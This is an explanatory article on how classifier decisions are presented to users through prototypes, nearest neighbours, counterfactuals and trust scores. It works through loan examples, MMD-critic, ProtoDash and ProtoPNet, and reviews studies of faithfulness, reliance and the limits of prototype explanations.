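# Prototypes, counterfactual explanations and trust scores: how they present a classifier's decisions to users

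## A classifier's decision and what a user needs to know about it

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, usually with a probability for each. A bank may use one to sort loan applications into "approve" and "refuse", and a hospital may use one to pick out the scans that a radiologist should see first. Someone then has to act on the output, such as a loan officer who can overrule a refusal or the applicant who receives it, and neither learns much from the word "refuse" alone. Researchers in explainable AI, which aims to make models' outputs understandable to people, have therefore devised ways to present a decision with additional information, including examples that resemble the case, the smallest change that would have altered the result, and a signal of how far a user can rely on the prediction.

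### Inputs, classes and the boundary between them

A classifier's features are the pieces of information it takes in about a case. Its training data are past cases, usually labelled with the right answer, that a learning procedure uses to set the numbers inside the model. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) built two ordinary classifiers for an experiment on how people use AI advice, reported in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. One takes a record from US census data (age, education, occupation, weekly hours and a few more features) and predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000. The other takes an online biography and predicts which of five professions the person has. On cases kept out of training, the income classifier was right 80.8% of the time and the biography classifier 75.4%. A user would therefore see a wrong prediction for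 about one in five census records and one in four biographies, and couldn't tell from the predicted class alone which predictions were wrong.

A much smaller classifier can be worked by hand. Suppose a bank's model has two features, income and debt, both in thousands, and computes a score:

s = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 2

It returns "approve" if s is above 0 and "refuse" otherwise. The numbers 0.1, 0.2 and 2 are invented and stand in for what training would have set. A standard formula turns the score into a probability:

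P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

The result lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 0.5 when s is 0. Applicant P has an income of 40 and a debt of 15, so s = 4 − 3 − 2 = −1. Applicant Q has an income of 90 and a debt of 40, so s = 9 − 8 − 2 = −1. For both, the probability of approval is 0.27, and the classifier returns "refuse" with a confidence of 0.73. Confidence here means the probability that the model assigns to its predicted class. The bank also has four past cases on file, and the sign of s matches the label of each one.

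| Case | Income | Debt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant P | 40 | 15 | refused, confidence 0.73 |
| Applicant Q | 90 | 40 | refused, confidence 0.73 |
| Past case A | 35 | 15 | refused |
| Past case B | 30 | 20 | refused |
| Past case C | 50 | 10 | approved |
| Past case D | 60 | 10 | approved |

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one class to another. For the loan model it is the straight line income = 20 + 2 × debt, so someone with a debt of 10 crosses it at an income of 40. Few classifiers used in practice have a boundary that can be drawn. Chen and colleagues used random forests, which combine the votes of many small decision trees. The boundary of a random forest has irregular steps and lies in a space with one dimension for each feature.

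Chen and colleagues draw on other researchers' theoretical framework, which separates how the model decides (the model boundary) from how somebody ought to decide (the task boundary). The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and the line above only approximates who they are. Suppose Q's debt is a mortgage on a house whose sale completes next week. The model has no feature for this, but a loan officer may know it and may be right to overrule the refusal. An explanation of the model boundary helps the officer catch an error only if the officer can compare it with some knowledge of the task.

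Calling two cases similar requires a way to measure the distance between them. With two numerical features, such as income and debt, we can plot the cases on a plane and measure the distance directly. Text and images must first be turned into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent inputs internally and between which distances are meaningful. Chen and colleagues embedded each biography as a "bag of words", which records the words in a text but not their order, so biographies that share many words are close together. Neural networks learn their embeddings during training, and closeness in these embeddings can reflect similarities that aren't found in any single word or pixel.

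### What the two applicants could ask

P and Q receive the same outputs, "refuse" and "0.73". These don't show that P has a modest income and is similar to past cases, while Q's income and debt are both far outside the range in the file.

Either applicant, or the officer, might want to know which other cases resemble this one. The display could show P beside past case A, or beside a prototype, which is an example (or part of one) that represents a class or a group of similar cases. An applicant may care more about what would have changed the result. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the model's output, though finding that change is a separate problem. The applicant may also be unable to make the change. An action a person can take in the world to get a better decision is usually called recourse. The officer needs to know how far she can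 rely on this particular prediction. She could use the model's confidence or the trust score, which is the case's distance to the nearest other class divided by its distance to the predicted class. The trust score therefore depends on where the case lies rather than on the model's own probability.

In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) attribute similar questions to people who work with predictions. They argue that if a model flags a transaction as fraudulent, a bare yes or no is inadequate, because people need to know why, which factors counted and how confident the prediction is. Decision-makers also want to know how the prediction would change under a feasible intervention. The researchers say they draw on practical experience and personal insight as well as the literature, so this is an informed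 account of users' needs rather than a measurement of them.

These explanations answer different questions, so one is a poor substitute for another. P cannot work out from a resemblance to A how much more income would have been enough, and a counterfactual for Q does not show whether the model can be trusted on a case so unlike those in the file.

### Faithfulness and persuasiveness

Suppose the bank tells P that it refused the application because P has lived at their present address for less than a year. P may find this sensible, but it is false because the model doesn't use time at an address. If the bank instead explained that each thousand of debt counts twice as much as each thousand of income, P might find this arbitrary, but it would describe what the model computes.

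Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Persuasiveness, which many authors call plausibility, is how convincing people find the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines persuasiveness as independent of whether the model was correct or the interpretation faithful, and treats pursuing it in AI explanations as an ethical issue. The worry is that a designer who tunes explanations until people find them convincing will get explanations that also convince people when the model is wrong.

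Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge acts on a false belief about how the model reached its prediction. They add that people cannot assess faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Readers can check an explanation of the loan formula only because the formula is printed above.

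How faithful explanations of large models are remains unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can measure faithfulness only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model explaining its own answer can give a wrong answer and still describe its reasoning faithfully. Such an explanation is valuable because a reader can find the mistake in it, which they could not do if a convincing explanation misstated the reasoning.

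### What experiments measure

Since an explanation can be faithful and useless, or unfaithful and popular, it matters a great deal which outcome an experiment records.

Simulatability is how well a person can predict the model's output on new inputs. In the version that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, which they credit to Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, participants see an input and an explanation, then guess the model's decision without access to the model. Someone who understands the loan classifier should expect it to approve an applicant with an income of 70 and a debt of 20. The test measures how well participants predict the model's decision, which may be wrong, and a participant can do well on it without making better decisions.

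The accuracy of the joint decision is the share of correct final decisions that a person makes with the model's help. Researchers differ on what to compare it with. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some ask whether the person and AI together do better than the person alone. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use the term complementarity when the final decisions are better than the AI's own would have been. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, require the pair to do better than either alone. A display can pass the first test simply by getting people to defer to a model that is more accurate than they are.

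Users' accuracy is not evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

Reliance is behaviour: following a prediction or overriding it. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following it when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. The simplest method is to count these cases, but Schemmer and colleagues object that the count mixes persuasion with coincidence. An officer who would have refused Q anyway has not relied on the classifier in any interesting sense. They therefore have participants decide once alone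 and once more after seeing the advice, and compute two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person began wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Schoeffer and colleagues point out two problems with this method. In many real settings, nobody makes an independent decision before the AI's recommendation arrives, and people may cling to an answer they have already given. Even so, 20 of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) used a design with more than one step. Thirteen of the 22 measured overreliance, but only eight measured underreliance. This imbalance is a problem because a display that led people to reject every prediction would score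 perfectly on overreliance.

Finally, researchers ask participants how they feel about the system, usually on a numbered scale. Trust in this sense is an attitude, the expectation that the system will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain. Schemmer and colleagues measured it by averaging four items, including "I think I can trust the AI." Satisfaction and usefulness are rated in the same way. These ratings are unrelated to the trust score, which is a ratio of distances. People's attitudes may also differ from their behaviour. For example, someone may distrust a bank adviser but follow the advice because it seems the best available, or trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation.

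In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half of them also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI's prediction. Trust, measured by questionnaire, hardly differed between the groups, at 4.45 out of 7 without the highlights and 4.40 with them. Relative AI reliance, however, was 29.6% without them and 38.9% with them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). The questionnaire alone would have missed this possible effect of the explanations.

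### How trust can rise while decisions get worse

The opposite error is more dangerous. In the invented figures below, a loan officer reviews ten applications with a classifier that is right on seven of them, and she sees only its predictions. For ten comparable applications, she also sees an explanation that is persuasive whether or not the prediction is right.

| | Prediction only | With persuasive explanation |
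|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed (of 7) | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong predictions followed (of 3) | 1 | 3 |
| Correct final decisions (of 10) | 8 | 7 |
| Trust rating (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 5.8 |

The officer's trust in the classifier rises, and she now agrees with it in ten cases instead of seven. She no longer underrelies on it, but she accepts all three of its mistakes, including two she used to catch, and makes one more wrong decision overall than before. She has become redundant, because the bank would get the same seven correct decisions from the classifier alone.

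Schoeffer and colleagues do the same arithmetic for ten recommendations, seven of which are right. A person who follows all ten is right 70% of the time. A person who follows exactly seven may be right 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time, depending on which seven. The number of recommendations people follow is therefore a poor measure of how well they choose which ones to follow.

Their analysis also shows when more deference improves decisions. An officer who follows seven predictions in ten, with no idea which are wrong, will on average follow 4.9 of the seven right ones and override 0.9 of the three wrong ones, making 5.8 correct decisions. If an explanation persuades her to follow every prediction, she makes seven. The persuasive explanation harms the officer in the table only because she could spot some errors and stopped doing so. People can spot errors only if the errors follow a pattern.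 Schemmer and colleagues note that if a model's mistakes are random and nobody can detect them, the best policy is always to follow a model that does better than the person on average and never to follow one that does worse.

Overall accuracy, or even overall appropriate reliance, can rise without people getting better at telling good predictions from bad ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding plain-language explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on whether participants followed the advice did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice, and participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%).

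An unchanged average can also mislead. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people judging incomes were right 61.1% of the time on their own and 60.6% of the time when they saw the AI's prediction with a chart of how much each feature had contributed. But their accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong. The experiment had 26 participants split over two tasks, and Chen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. Both shifts were statistically significant on the biography task but fell just short of the usual threshold on the income task.

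## Choosing real examples to represent a class or explain a case

A bank may show a loan officer past cases beside an application for quite different reasons. A class prototype represents a whole group, so the same typical refusal would appear beside every refused application. A nearest neighbour is the past case closest to this applicant. An influential training case is one whose presence in the training data changed the prediction. If the screen calls all of them "similar cases", the officer can't tell what each one is meant to show.

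The bank could measure influence directly by retraining the model without one past case, recording how much the prediction changes, and repeating this for every case. Influence functions estimate this change without retraining, using the slope and curvature of the training error at the model's current settings. An influential case may look nothing like the applicant. Suppose that without one past case, training would have set the weight on debt at 0.19 instead of 0.2. P's score would rise by 0.15 and Q's by 0.4. Q's rises more because Q has more debt, even if Q has nothing in common with the omitted case. For deep neural networks, influence function estimates can differ greatly from the results of retraining. Prototypes and neighbours are easier to obtain because they require only a measure of similarity.

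### Prototypes and criticisms

*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) argues that prototypes alone rarely convey what a complex set of data is like. A bank that displayed only typical refusals would hide the unusual ones. The paper's method, MMD-critic, therefore selects prototypes and then adds criticisms, which are real examples that the prototypes represent badly. Given the data points 1, 2, 3 and 10, for example, it could select 2 as a prototype and 10 as a criticism.

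The method starts from a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of any two points. Here the kernel is k(x, y) = e^−|x−y|. It equals 1 for identical points, 0.37 for points one apart and 0.14 for points two apart. The point 10 has a similarity below 0.001 to each of the other points.

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of points differ in distribution. MMD-critic looks for prototypes whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the full data. For n data points and a set S of m prototypes, this is the same as maximising

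J(S) = (2 / nm) × (sum of similarities between data points and prototypes) − (1 / m²) × (sum of similarities among the prototypes)

The first term rewards prototypes that are close to many data points. The second penalises prototypes that are close to one another, and it includes each prototype's similarity to itself.

Comparing every possible set of prototypes soon becomes impractical, so MMD-critic selects them greedily, at each step adding the one that gives the highest J. With a single prototype the second term is always 1, so the method first picks 2, the point with the highest total similarity to the data.

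| Point | Total similarity to the data | J as the only prototype | Witness value once 2 is the prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.503 | −0.248 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 1.736 | −0.132 | −0.566 |
| 3 | 1.504 | −0.248 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 1.001 | −0.499 | 0.250 |

The last column contains the witness function, which MMD-critic uses to find criticisms:

w(x) = (average similarity of x to the data) − (average similarity of x to the prototypes)

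A large positive value means there are data near x but no prototype to represent them. A large negative value means the prototypes overrepresent that region, as happens at 2. MMD-critic excludes the prototypes and selects the point where w is furthest from zero, which is 10. When it selects several criticisms, it also adds a term (the logarithm of the determinant of their similarity matrix) that falls as the criticisms become more alike, to avoid selecting only near-copies of one outlier. For a single criticism, this term is zero.

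The point 10 is a criticism only because the selection stopped at one prototype. With two prototypes, J is higher if the second is 10 (0.184) than if it is 1 or 3 (0.126), so 10 becomes a prototype. Whether a case appears as typical or as an exception can therefore depend on how many prototypes the designer asked for. The word "criticism" also does not imply that the classifier got the case wrong, because the calculation does not use a classifier.

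Kim and colleagues computed the similarity between photographs of dogs from a neural network's embeddings, which have 2,048 numbers per image. The criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. In slides on the paper, also titled *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Jitkrittum (2017) asks how much these results depend on the choice of embedding. The question is fair because the embedding is the only information the method has about the pictures.

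### Weighted prototypes for a single applicant

MMD-critic gives all its prototypes equal weight, so if it selects 2 and 10, they count equally even though 2 has two close neighbours and 10 has none. *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) gives each prototype its own weight of zero or more. At each step, the algorithm scores every remaining candidate by its average similarity to the data minus its weighted similarity to the prototypes already chosen. It adds the candidate with the highest score, then recomputes all the weights. On the four points, it also selects 2 and then 10, with weights of 0.43 and 0.25, or 63% and 37% of the total.

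The weights also affect the mathematical guarantees. Greedy selection in MMD-critic is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible J if different points are barely similar. Under the conditions Jitkrittum lists, no two of four points could have a similarity above 1/85, but neighbouring points in the example have a similarity of 0.37. Gurumoorthy and colleagues prove a guarantee for ProtoDash without this limit on similarity, although its strength varies with the data.

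ProtoDash can choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another, and the dataset it represents can be a single person's data. AI Explainability 360, a software toolkit from IBM, includes a demonstration for loan officers that uses ProtoDash in this way. Its data are 10,459 applications by US homeowners for a line of credit, with 23 features such as the number of accounts paid on time. A small neural network predicts whether an applicant will keep up the payments and is right on 72% of test cases. For one applicant whom the network rejected, ProtoDash selects five training cases, with weights of 0.78, 0.08, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.01.

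When the target is one applicant, the first prototype is the most similar candidate. Later ones must resemble the applicant in ways the earlier ones don't. The tutorial presents this as an advantage over nearest neighbours. An applicant may resemble one refused customer in having few satisfactory accounts and another in having heavy debts, whereas the nearest neighbours might all resemble the applicant in the same way.

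The demonstration's interpretation of the result is less convincing. In its example, a bank employee notices that the applicant belongs to a group of rejected applicants with similar delinquency behaviour, and therefore refuses the loan. But neither the applicant nor the top prototype has late payments on any account. The tutorial's own data guide associates a clean record with lower risk, so this similarity is not a reason to refuse the loan.

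### The nearest past cases to P and Q

A nearest-neighbour explanation needs only a distance measure, not a selection algorithm. For the two loan applicants, we can divide income by 10 and debt by 5, so that an income gap of 10 counts as much as a debt gap of 5, and then take the straight-line distance between the resulting points. P becomes (4, 3) and past case A becomes (3.5, 3), so they are 0.5 apart.

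| Past case | Result | Distance from P | Distance from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | refused | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| B | refused | 1.4 | 7.2 |
| C | approved | 1.4 | 7.2 |
| D | approved | 2.2 | 6.7 |

P's nearest case is A, which the bank refused. A has the same debt and slightly less income, so an officer who thinks A's refusal was sound has some reason to accept P's refusal too, though P's extra income might matter.

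Q's nearest case is D, which the bank approved. D is more than 13 times as far from Q as A is from P, and the other three cases are hardly any further away than D. The file therefore contains nobody like Q, and D's approval doesn't show that refusing Q was wrong. The officer can see this only if the display includes the distance. If the screen showed only D and its result, the officer might conclude that the model had made a mistake.

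The choice of D is also sensitive to how the bank scales debt. If the bank divided debt by 4 instead of 5, Q's nearest case would be B, at a distance of 7.8 compared with 8.1 for D. The example beside Q would then change from an approval to a refusal, even though Q and the classifier had stayed the same. P's nearest case is A however the bank scales the two features, because A is closest to P in income and identical in debt.

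With more features, a designer has many more such choices to make, including how to weigh a difference in occupation against a difference in age and whether to count a feature that hardly affects the prediction. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) note in *Overlooked and Underutilized* that standard distances fail to capture which cases are functionally similar. They add that these distances become unstable in tables with very many columns, because all the cases are about equally far apart.

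### When an example describes the classifier

The scales used for P and Q happen to match the loan formula, which counts a thousand of debt twice as heavily as a thousand of income. Even so, the distance between two cases doesn't show how differently the model scores them. P and Q are 7.1 apart on these scales but get the same score, because Q's extra income offsets the extra debt in the model, while the distance adds the two gaps together.

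Examples chosen from raw data describe the data, and they describe the classifier only if the classifier supplied the labels or the distance measure used to choose them. If the bank ran MMD-critic on applications its staff refused in the past, it would get typical human refusals. To learn what the model typically refuses, the bank would have to run MMD-critic on the applications the model refused. The two groups are the same in the four-case file, but they rarely will be in practice.

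In IBM's demonstration, ProtoDash searches only among training cases that the network placed in the same class as the applicant, and it compares them on rescaled raw features. The demonstration prints the network's class for each prototype in the column where the original data record whether the customer fell behind. An officer who reads "Bad" beside a prototype would naturally think that this person missed payments, but the label means only that the network predicted it. The network's class matches the recorded outcome for 74% of the training cases.

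Searching only within the predicted class also means that every example agrees with the prediction, so the examples can illustrate it but can't give the officer a reason to doubt it. For Q, this rule would remove D and show B, a refused applicant with a third of Q's income and half the debt. The officer would never learn that the closest case on file was an approval.

The distance can also come from the classifier. For the loan model, the simplest distance is the difference between two scores. A's score is −1.5, which is 0.5 from both P's and Q's, so A becomes the nearest case for both. This distance reflects the model, which treats P and Q as identical, but it hides how far Q lies from everyone in the file. For a neural network, designers can measure distance between the embeddings in one of its internal layers, which keep more of the input than the final score does. For a random forest,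 they can count how many trees place two cases in the same final branch. Karolczak and Stefanowski recommend measures of this kind, so that closeness reflects how the model treats the cases.

### The argument for prototypes in tabular data

In the same paper, Karolczak and Stefanowski argue that researchers have neglected prototypes for tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as loan files). Most explanations of such data score the importance of each feature, which may leave someone without technical training dozens of scores to weigh. A prototype gives that person a concrete example to compare with the case. Karolczak and Stefanowski see prototypes as a quick first check, after which users can turn to feature scores or counterfactuals if something looks wrong.

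They also argue from geometry that feature scores show which dimensions matter and counterfactuals show where the decision boundary lies, but neither necessarily shows that a case such as Q is far from all past cases. Karolczak and Stefanowski's further claim that prototypes confirm that the model is working between known examples is too strong. A nearby prototype shows that similar data exist, but the model may still base its prediction on an irrelevant feature that those data share.

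Karolczak and Stefanowski prefer prototypical parts to whole records, because a person can recognise a photograph at a glance but must read a 500-column record one value at a time. Prototypical parts are ranges of a few features that the model uses together, such as an income between $15,000 and $25,000 combined with a debt above $5,000, which a bank might call financial instability. Image classifiers such as ProtoPNet already compare parts of pictures with stored prototypes, but a table has no adjacent pixels from which to cut out a part. Much of what Karolczak and Stefanowski recommend doesn't exist yet. They say the few similar attempts for tables have serious limits. One requires users to define the concepts with their own examples, another picks out features without showing which values matter, and a third is specific to medical laboratory tests.

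The psychological evidence is weaker than Karolczak and Stefanowski's argument suggests. They claim that people prefer examples and understand them better, but their main support is a user study on images, text and audio, with no tables. Their own remark about the 500-column record is a good reason to doubt that the study's results apply to tables. The pilot study by Kim and colleagues can't make up for this, since it had four participants and used photographs of animals. Karolczak and Stefanowski also cite experiments in which feature scores made people worse at detecting a faulty model or more willing to accept wrong predictions. These results count against feature scores, but prototypes could easily have the same effect.

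Karolczak and Stefanowski also appeal to the representativeness heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Psychologists know this habit largely as a source of error, because a strong resemblance distracts people from how common each outcome is. Karolczak and Stefanowski expect that a prototype which clashes with the user's own idea of the class will prompt closer scrutiny. They may be right, but a resemblance could also end scrutiny too early. In IBM's demonstration, an imaginary employee accepts a poor reason for refusal because the examples look alike, though this is not evidence about real officers. Karolczak and Stefanowski concede that the claimed cognitive benefits remain largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings.

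Karolczak and Stefanowski also overstate the neglect, at least for whole records. Gurumoorthy and colleagues applied ProtoDash to a retailer's data and to 40 public health questionnaires, and IBM built its loan demonstration on the same method. Karolczak and Stefanowski cite neither the paper nor the demonstration. But Gurumoorthy and colleagues judged their prototypes by predictive performance, expert feedback and agreement with published health research, and didn't test whether seeing prototypes helps loan officers make better decisions.

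Real examples can also compromise customers' privacy. Showing A to P would disclose the income and debt of someone the bank turned down, and an applicant who knew A might recognise them. Karolczak and Stefanowski propose synthetic prototypes with mathematical guarantees of privacy. A synthetic applicant would protect A but would have no repayment history for the officer to check.

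## Image classifiers that compare parts with stored prototypes

The bank's formula doesn't use the four past cases displayed beside P's and Q's applications, so it would refuse both applicants without them. A designer can instead build a classifier that predicts by comparing the input with stored examples. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) did this for photographs with ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), and most later work of this kind builds on that design. MMD-critic selects whole examples from existing data, whereas ProtoPNet learns its prototypes during training, and each one represents part of a picture, such as the head of one species of sparrow.

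### From a photograph to a class score

ProtoPNet starts with a convolutional network, a neural network for images that applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture. It turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell corresponds roughly to one patch of the photograph and contains an embedding, which is a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. A prototype is a list of the same length. Chen, Li and colleagues trained ProtoPNet to recognise 200 species of bird and gave each species ten prototypes, so the network compares each photograph's 49 cells with 2,000 prototypes.

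For each pair, it computes the squared distance d² between the cell's embedding and the prototype, then converts this into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is the natural one, and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero when the two embeddings are identical. With ε set to 0.0001, two distances work out as follows:

- If d² = 0.1, the similarity is log(1.1 / 0.1001) = 2.40.
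- If d² = 1, the similarity is log(2 / 1.0001) = 0.69.

Identical embeddings would score 9.21, and the similarity approaches zero as the distance grows.

Each prototype now has 49 similarities, one per cell, and ProtoPNet keeps only the largest, which measures how strongly the part is present somewhere in the photograph. The prediction doesn't depend on which cell matched or how many did. In a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the head prototype for that species scored 3.954 and the head prototype for Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447. Under the formula, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

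Finally, the network computes a score for each class by multiplying each similarity by a weight for that class and adding the results. Suppose there were only these two species, with one prototype each, and the largest similarities were 2.40 for the clay-coloured sparrow and 0.69 for Brewer's. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for the other. The clay-coloured sparrow scores 2.40 − 0.5 × 0.69 = 2.05, and Brewer's sparrow scores 0.69 − 0.5 × 2.40 = −0.51. With two classes, applying the loan formula to the difference between the scores gives the clay-coloured sparrow a probability of 0.93.

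### Three stages of training

In the first stage, training adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together, while the final weights stay fixed at 1 and −0.5. It penalises wrong predictions, photographs with no cell close to a prototype of their own species, and photographs with a cell close to a prototype of another species.

At the end of this stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that may not match any picture. An earlier model used a second network to turn such lists back into images, but it failed to produce realistic ones when trained on natural photographs. The second stage of ProtoPNet's training, projection, therefore replaces each prototype with the nearest cell embedding from the training photographs of the same species. Each prototype is then the embedding of one cell in a real photograph, so there is an image to display.

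Projection could change the classifier's predictions because it moves the prototypes. Chen, Li and colleagues prove that a correct prediction will stay the same if the prototypes move very little and the leading class is far enough ahead. The required lead is large, at least 13.9 points with ten prototypes per class.

The third stage adjusts only the final weights, pushing those that connect a prototype to other species towards zero. If the −0.5 in the sparrow example became 0, the scores would be 2.40 and 0.69, and the probability would fall from 0.93 to 0.85. The classifier would then score each species by the bird's resemblance to it, without subtracting points for resemblance to other species.

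An image classifier can use prototypes without losing much accuracy. Adding them to six convolutional networks changed each network's accuracy on cropped bird photographs by between −3.5 and +2.9 percentage points.

### Why the design counts as interpretable

For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, ProtoPNet can display the bird's head beside a stored prototype of a head, with a similarity of 6.499, and its wing beside a stored prototype of a wing, with a similarity of 4.392. These numbers go into the class score, so a user who has all the similarities and weights can recompute the prediction. Users can't do this with explanations that researchers fit to a finished network, because the network made its prediction without them.

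The same arithmetic works on the loan cases. Suppose the bank replaced its formula with a classifier that stores past case A as its prototype of a refusal and D as its prototype of an approval. The classifier uses the rescaled distances from the nearest-neighbour comparison and gives each prototype a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other.

| Applicant | Similarity to A (refused) | Similarity to D (approved) | Probability of refusal |
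|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.61 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Q | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The original formula gave both applicants 0.73. The new classifier separates them, and an officer can see from the two tiny similarities that Q resembles neither stored prototype. Q's probability of 0.50 wouldn't show this alone, because an applicant equally close to both prototypes would get the same value.

The officer can check these distances because she knows what income and debt are, but ProtoPNet measures distances between lists of hundreds of numbers that have no individual meaning to a user. The user can follow the addition at the end, but has to assume that a small distance reflects a resemblance they would recognise.

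### When the network's similarity differs from people's

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested the assumption that patches close in the embedding look alike to people, and vice versa.

They took 200 bird photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and found the five best-matching prototypes for each. They then searched for tiny changes to the pixels, at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, that would make a prototype match a different part of the picture better than the part it had matched before. This worked for at least one of the five prototypes in 99.5% of the photographs with one underlying network and 93.0% with another. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched a bird's stomach after the change, although the picture looked the same to a person and the network still classified the species correctly.

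Training the network on deliberately altered images reduced these success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about 20 percentage points. The attack relies on deliberately designed noise, so its success rates are weak evidence of how often such mismatches arise by accident.

Their second experiment is more worrying because the fault could easily occur in practice. They heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as JPEGs and left those of the other 100 alone. A hospital could create a similar pattern by collecting scans of one disease from an older machine. One of the resulting networks correctly classified 80.2% of test photographs when the same species' photographs were compressed, but only 44.8% of the originals. It had learned to use faint traces of compression to tell species apart. The display still showed parts of birds,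 and a user could not have discovered from it that compression mattered. Compressing training photographs at random, whatever the species, largely solved the problem, with accuracy of 74.7% on the compressed test set and 76.3% on the originals.

In both experiments the displayed similarities were the ones the network used, so the display was faithful in that narrow sense. ProtoPNet gives only a number for a match, and users go wrong when they supply the reason themselves, such as "both birds have a striped head". Even without tampering, it may be unclear whether a match depends on colour, shape or texture, and the HIVE user study found a clear gap between people's judgements of similarity and the model's. In *This looks like what?*, a survey of such models, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) recommend changing one property of the picture, such as its colour, to see whether the prototype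 still matches.

### Locating the part that matched

To show where a prototype matched, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 by 7 grid of similarities into a heat map the size of the photograph. It then draws the smallest rectangle that encloses the highest 5% of values (about 2,500 of 50,176 pixels). This method assumes that the top-left cell of the grid describes the top-left corner of the photograph.

The assumption that the marked part of the picture produced the match is doubtful, because each layer of a convolutional network combines neighbouring cells from the layer below. After many layers, one cell can depend on a large area or even the whole picture. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) questions whether it is fair to say that only about 5% of the picture contributed to a match when every cell depends on every pixel. A radiologist who saw a rectangle around a shadow on the lung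 might conclude that the shadow produced the match, even though a label in the corner of the scan had contributed to it.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, call this problem spatial explanation misalignment. Their benchmark measures it by altering the picture outside the highlighted area. If the highlighting is right, the similarity to the prototype should hardly change.

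Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, ran tests of this kind on three designs, using more careful highlighting that traces each similarity back through the network to the pixels. The highlighting worked best for PIPNet, a later design whose training encourages two altered copies of the same patch to activate the same prototype. For the original ProtoPNet, the matches also depended on areas that the highlighting missed. Better highlighting therefore helps only to a degree, because a small rectangle can't show everything a prototype responds to when it responds to much of the picture.

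### Too many prototypes, and some on the background

Although ProtoPNet's display usually shows a handful of matches, the full calculation is much larger. Schlinge and colleagues counted a prototype as active if its similarity was more than a tenth of the highest similarity for that photograph. They also tested ProtoPool, in which different classes can share prototypes. Their results for the 200 bird species were:

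| Model | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Active in an average photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPNet after pruning | 69.1% | 1,892 | 1,262 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 |
| PIPNet | 74.0% | 858 | 68 |

A user who wants to know why one species scored highly has fewer prototypes to examine than the last column suggests. In ProtoPNet, 99.3% of the final weights were zero, so on average only about 14 prototypes affected each species' score. But explaining why one species outscored the other 199 could involve many more.

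Chen, Li and colleagues noticed that prototypes that land on the background tend to resemble patches from several species, so they proposed pruning the prototypes that did. In the 2025 tests, pruning removed only about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes, and the remaining ones overlapped the background about as much as before. PIPNet's prototypes were fewer and more stable than ProtoPNet's but covered more background. In all three designs, a single prototype tended to match different parts of the bird in different photographs. The models were trained differently than in the original papers, and their accuracy was roughly 5 to 10 percentage points lower, so better-trained versions might do better on these measures too.

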